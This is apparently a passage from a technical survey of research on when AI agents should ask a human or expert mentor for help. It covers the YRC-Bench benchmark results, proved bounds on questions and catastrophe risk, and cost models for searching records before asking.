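| Climber (video game) | Easy to hard | No significant difference |
| Ten other video games | Easy to hard | Clearly behind |
| Packing pairs of objects (robot arm) | New objects and colours | Behind by 13.7% |
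| Separating piles | New objects and colours | Behind by 20.9% |
| Assembling kits | New objects and colours | Behind by 30.7% |
| Putting a block in a bowl | New objects and colours | Behind by 35.1% |
| Stacking a pyramid | New objects and colours | Behind by 40.3% |

In packing, for example, the weakest full-access version scored 0.83 and the best other method 0.73. Danesh and colleagues attribute the success in LavaGap to the lava, which separates safe moves, where the novice is confident, from dangerous ones, where it is not. In Climber, the confidence rules apparently left familiar obstacles to the novice and called the expert for new kinds of gap.

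No method without full access came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues conclude that none is reliably better than the rest, and advise designers to test several. Counting first places is a crude comparison, though, because it gives no credit to a method that finishes a close second everywhere. Even if all 16 of these methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a similar spread, with the luckiest method coming first in three or four environments.

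The same problem affects their evidence for rehearsal. They take it as a sign that rehearsal works that methods using it came first in 14 environments. But 13 of the 16 methods used it, so these methods would come first in about 15 environments if all 16 were equally likely to win. A better test is to choose the setting under the real test conditions instead of by rehearsal. This barely improved the best method's score in most environments, with the video games Bossfight and CoinRun as notable exceptions, so rehearsal usually led to a good choice among the available candidates.

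Asking at random surprisingly beat more elaborate methods in several environments. It is a demanding baseline because its rate can be tuned, so an agent that scores below it has asked either at the wrong times or the wrong number of times. Measuring confidence worked better than detecting unfamiliar situations, significantly so in 10 of the 19 environments. A situation can look new but still be easy for the novice, or look familiar but require a different move.

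Danesh and colleagues trace most of the remaining gap to the simplicity of the policies. A threshold on one number can't express a rule such as "call the expert until the door is open". When they instead used rehearsal to choose among the full-access candidates, scores rose substantially in 10 environments. Those candidates could express more complex rules, but they had also trained on the new tasks with the real expert, and either advantage could account for the gain. Training an equally complex policy entirely in rehearsal, with the weakened copy and the novice, would separate the two. The benchmark software allows this, but they left it for future work.

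In 15 of the 19 environments, the full-access policies did better when they could observe the surroundings directly than when they had only the novice's internal signals. An agent that has only ever worked alone apparently does not develop a clear signal of when it needs help. Exceptions are more likely in the grid worlds, where the surroundings are so simple that the novice's network already captures most of what matters.

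## Proved limits on how few questions can suffice

In YRC-Bench, the asking policy could not change once the test began. If an agent can keep learning from its oracle after deployment, researchers can prove how many questions are enough. Their theorems bound the total number of questions and the total regret over a run of T steps. Regret is how much less reward the agent earns than a comparison policy, usually that of the oracle, which this literature calls a mentor. If the comparison policy earns 900 points and the agent earns 850, the regret is 50.

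A total grows sublinearly if its average per step falls towards zero as the run gets longer. For example, an agent whose questions grow like the square root of the number of steps asks 100 in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in 1,000,000 steps. Its rate of asking falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000. If regret is also sublinear, the agent eventually does nearly as well as its mentor while rarely asking for help.

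### When one mistake can end the run

Sublinear regret is a weak guarantee when mistakes can be fatal. If each mistake has a 5 percent chance of destroying a robot, then a robot that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps survives with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore give the agent a different aim. Let μₜ be its chance of avoiding disaster in round t, provided it has avoided disaster so far. The agent tries to maximise the product

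μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its chance of getting through the whole run. Small risks compound quickly in a product. With a 0.999 chance of safety in every round, the agent gets through 1,000 rounds with a probability of only about 0.37. To reach 99 percent, it would have to reduce the risk to about 1 in 100,000 per round. Regret is now the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the total has to approach zero as T grows, not just the average.

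The agent never observes μₜ, because in practice we see whether a disaster happened and not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who names an action for the current input. To use that answer elsewhere, the agent relies on an assumption called local generalization. If it copies the action that the mentor chose for a different input, its chance of safety differs from what the mentor's own choice would give by at most

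L × (distance between the two inputs)

where L is a fixed number.

Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that, without further conditions, any algorithm whose number of questions grows sublinearly can face a problem in which it almost certainly fails and the mentor never does. In a numerical version of their construction, inputs fall evenly between 0 and 1, there are two actions, and L is 1. The line is divided into 10,000 sections, and a separate coin toss for each section decides which action is perfectly safe there. The other action carries no risk at the edges of the section and a risk of 1 in 20,000 in the middle, or 1 in 40,000 on average.

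An answer in one section reveals nothing about the next. With 1,000 questions for 1,000,000 rounds, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong in about half of them. It therefore takes the risky action about 450,000 times and survives with a probability of

(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 1 in 77,000

The construction works because there are more sections than questions but far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that the agent would survive with probability at least 0.6 even if it chose wrong every time.

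### What makes success possible

The coin-toss mentor is hard to imitate because its policy has no pattern. The positive result requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known class of limited complexity, measured by the VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs to which policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. Policies of the form "brake if the obstacle is nearer than x metres" have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one.

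The inputs must also be somewhat random. For some σ between 0 and 1, no group of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform draw. If an adversary can choose the exact inputs, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner told the right action after every round can always limit itself to d mistakes. This condition is stricter, and even the braking policies fail it.

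The algorithm asks for two reasons:

- In randomly chosen rounds, it asks whatever the input is, and gives less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answer.
- In the other rounds, it draws a candidate policy according to these weights and sees which action that policy proposes. It then looks for the closest stored input for which the mentor chose the same action, and asks if that input is too far away.

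In the second case, the agent is looking for a precedent. A nearby input does not count if the mentor did something else there.

The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the search for a precedent limits the risk each one adds. If n numbers describe each input, the agent's total extra risk over T rounds shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions it asks grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). With one number per input and a million rounds, the agent makes about 100 mistakes and asks about 100,000 questions. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, for a total of about 1 percent. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which could make them much larger.

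### Heaven or hell

In that model, the agent only has to avoid disaster. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to decision processes in which the agent must also earn reward, each action affects the next state, and some actions are irreversible.

A choice between two unlabelled actions illustrates the difficulty. One leads to heaven, where every later step earns a high reward, and the other to hell, where every later step earns a low one. An agent without help can only guess, and it can't learn from a wrong guess because it can never leave hell. Asking a mentor who knows which action leads to heaven solves the problem with a single question.

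In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) points out that algorithms with a random exploration phase, such as epsilon-greedy Q-learning, eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, with two actions and ε at 0.05, an agent that already prefers the safe action still takes the other one on 2.5 percent of steps, so its chance of avoiding the trap for 100 steps is 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8 percent.

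The definition of regret has to reflect this. Plaut and colleagues run the mentor and the agent for T steps each from the same starting point and compare their total rewards. If the reward is 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell, an agent in hell has a regret of T − 1. Some earlier definitions compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state, so an agent in hell incurs no regret, because all actions there are equally good.

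### From prediction to reward in three steps

The proof starts from a simple problem, predicting the mentor's action, and converts it in stages into the hard one. The last column of the table shows the bounds at each stage for a million steps, with each state described by one number and L = 1, starting from a single mistake and ignoring constants.

| Problem | What the agent does | Bound after a million steps |
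|---|---|---|
| Predict the mentor's action, with the answer revealed after every step | Runs a standard learner | 1 mistake |
| The same, but only questions reveal answers | Asks at random on 3.2% of steps and learns only from those | 32 mistakes |
| Mistakes can be catastrophic | Also asks when the nearest precedent is more than 0.001 away | Extra risk of 0.032 |
| Earn reward in a world with irreversible moves | The same as before | Regret of about 32,000 |

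The last row needs no new algorithm. For this part of the analysis, the researchers define a catastrophe as the agent's action leading somewhere the mentor's action would not have led. If the total risk of catastrophe is 3.2 percent, then at any later step the agent's chance of being in a given group of states differs from the mentor's by at most 3.2 percentage points. With rewards between 0 and 1, being in worse states therefore reduces the agent's reward by at most 0.032 per step, or 32,000 over the run. Taking worse actions in the same states adds comparatively little to this loss.

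The final bounds, up to a constant factor, are

regret: L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

questions: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ)

Here d is the VC dimension and Dⁿ is the average nth power of the greatest distance between any two states the agent visits. If d is instead a finite Littlestone dimension, the bounds hold even for the hardest possible sequences of states, and the terms in 1/σ disappear.

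Both totals are sublinear in T, but barely so when n is large. The next table shows the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question, ignoring all factors except the power of T, with the square-root rate for comparison.

| Numbers describing a state | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 22% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 10% |
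| 10 | 66% | 53% | 28% |
| Square-root growth, for comparison | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

With ten numbers per state, halving the share takes about four million times as many steps. Plaut and colleagues attribute this to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space with precedents, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data could greatly improve the bounds. The bounds guarantee that this many questions are enough in the worst case, so a particular task may need far fewer.

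### Learning without any reward

The agent in these theorems never observes a reward, not even for success or failure at the end of a run, so this is the extreme case of sparse feedback. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which are enough because they already take future consequences into account. When the mentor avoids an action that would lead to disaster later, the agent doesn't have to do the credit assignment itself, so a longer delay between the action and its consequences doesn't make learning harder.

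An agent that ignores rewards behaves the same way whatever they are, so one run satisfies the bound for every reward function that fits the assumptions. But it also can't find out that its mentor is wrong. In Avraham and Mirsky's Strategy problem, an agent that imitated the short-sighted expert perfectly would have zero regret and still fail on 99 percent of steps. Their Q-learning agent, which did see rewards, mostly avoided that expert where it mattered.

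### Search first, then ask

An agent may be able to find an answer by itself, at a cost. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study agents that lack a piece of information and share one busy person. An agent can search old records for the information or ask the person, who is available in each period with probability a. The information is in the records with probability p, and if it is there, each search finds it with probability α. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

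q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ)

This falls with every failure, because a failed search suggests that the records don't contain the answer.

The theorem concerns a blocked task, on which the agent can do nothing else until it has the information. An optimal policy searches until a fixed number of searches have failed, then submits its question. Four penalties determine that number: c for each search, w for each period of delay, κ (kappa) for submitting a question, and η (eta) for each answer.

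The paper's example sets p = 0.6, α = 0.5, a = 0.5, c = 0.1 and w = η = 1. Searching once more before asking saves q(k) × κ on average, because a successful search avoids the submission fee. Asking now saves a × (Y − η) on average, because if the person is available, the agent incurs η instead of Y, the expected cost of another search and everything after it. The table, calculated from the paper's formulas, compares the two savings when κ is 3.

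| Failed searches | Chance that the next succeeds | Expected fee saved by searching first | Gain from asking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.90 | 0.48 | Search |
| 1 | 21% | 0.64 | 0.66 | Ask |

The agent therefore searches once and asks if that fails. A higher submission fee makes it search for longer. The average wait for the person, 1/a periods, has much less effect. The next table gives the number of failures after which the agent asks, for two waiting times. The second column of thresholds applies the same formulas to a = 0.1.

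| Submission fee κ | Average wait of 2 periods | Average wait of 10 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 | 6 |

If the person is rarely available, asking one period earlier seldom helps, but when it does, it saves a long wait. These two effects nearly cancel here. With other penalties, a longer wait can make the agent ask sooner.

Waiting time matters more once the question is pending. The agent can keep searching while the person is away, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. It should do so as long as

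q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

since a successful search avoids both the answer fee and the expected wait. In the example, the agent gives up after five failures if the average wait is 2 periods and after seven if it is 10.

An efficient agent may ask sooner, and so more often, if it has other work to do while the person answers. In one case with a single possible search, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent when the agent has one unit of such work. With several agents, the best question to answer first can depend on all the waiting tasks. Wang and colleagues give an example in which task A should come before task B, but B should come first once a third task joins the queue. All these results assume that the agent knows the probabilities and that every answer is correct.

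### A mentor worth imitating

The guarantees for agents with mentors compare the agent with the mentor, so they are weak when the mentor is weak. Kosoy's guarantee requires less of the mentor, who must never enter a trap but needs only some small probability of taking the best action. The agent can then approach the best possible reward, because it knows the reward of each state and uses the mentor mainly to learn which actions are safe. It acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still considers plausible, the mentor might take the same action.

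The number of questions this takes also grows slowly with the horizon. With a discount factor γ, rewards matter for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and the number of questions grows like the fourth root of that horizon, which is about 32 for a million steps. But the agent must start with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the true one. With ten possible worlds, four actions and a mentor who takes the best action at least 10 percent of the time, the other factors in the bound multiply that fourth root by about 430, and the bound also includes an unspecified constant factor.

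An agent that sees outcomes can also learn to correct its oracle. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its algorithm learns corrections and decides which forecasts to buy, with regret of order √T × log T. The algorithm also allows for the fact that a useful expert can look too expensive early on, when the correction is still poor. However, the result assumes that the true outcome appears in every round and that buying a forecast never affects it. The bound also covers total cost rather than the number of questions, so the algorithm may query an expert in every round if that expert is always worth its fee.

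An agent without a mentor can still avoid harm by doing nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that either acts or abstains for a reward of zero. They prove that it can achieve sublinear regret if its situations come from a fixed distribution and it starts out knowing where its existing policy works. But if every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee this. An agent that abstains stays safe but doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted, whereas a mentor's answer is both safe and informative.

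### Familiar states in a stable world

Local generalization requires similar states to call for similar actions. If the risk of cancer jumped for any spot on an X-ray larger than 3 millimetres, an agent that measured similarity by size alone would wrongly treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as nearly the same. Plaut and colleagues assume the agent can measure the distance to the nearest precedent perfectly, though it doesn't need to know L or the right description of a state. They compare this ability to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. In YRC-Bench, real detectors were less useful than the agent's own confidence.

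The mentor's policy must also stay the same and depend only on what the agent can see. If a bridge closes after the mentor has recommended crossing it, the agent finds a similar past case and crosses without asking. Strategy doesn't meet the second condition, because the right letter depends on the partner's hidden choice. That choice changes from run to run, so stored answers don't help, and an agent that rarely asks must guess in most runs.

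*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows what happens next to depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent takes the most plausible models of the world, enough to cover, say, 95 percent of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. It is likely to ask the mentor for help when the mentor seems able to do much better. Over time, its chance of asking falls to zero and its policy becomes at least as good as the mentor's from the agent's current situation. This requires a calculation over all possible models that is intractable in general, and the results describe long-run behavior but don't limit the number of questions at any particular time.

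### The gap between these theorems and learned Q-values

None of these theorems applies to an agent that asks whenever Q(s, ask) is greater than Q(s, act). The algorithms in both papers by Plaut and colleagues ask at random or when no precedent is close enough, and never estimate the value of asking. Q-learning's own guarantee requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is unacceptable if an action can be fatal. It also assumes a fixed problem, but the value of acting alone changes as the task policy is trained.

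A regret bound proved for an agent that learns without advice need not hold once the agent can ask questions, even for the steps it takes alone between them. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* explains that advice changes which states the agent visits, and so the data it learns from.

The paper does prove a guarantee for its own rule, which subtracts a safety margin from the estimated gain. If the estimates are never off by more than that margin, the agent never asks when the answer is worth less than the penalty for asking. In the BabyAI tests, the margin that satisfied the theorem was about 2.14, more than any answer could be worth, so the agent never asked. The version that did better than never asking used a smaller margin estimated from separate calibration data, which the theorem doesn't cover.
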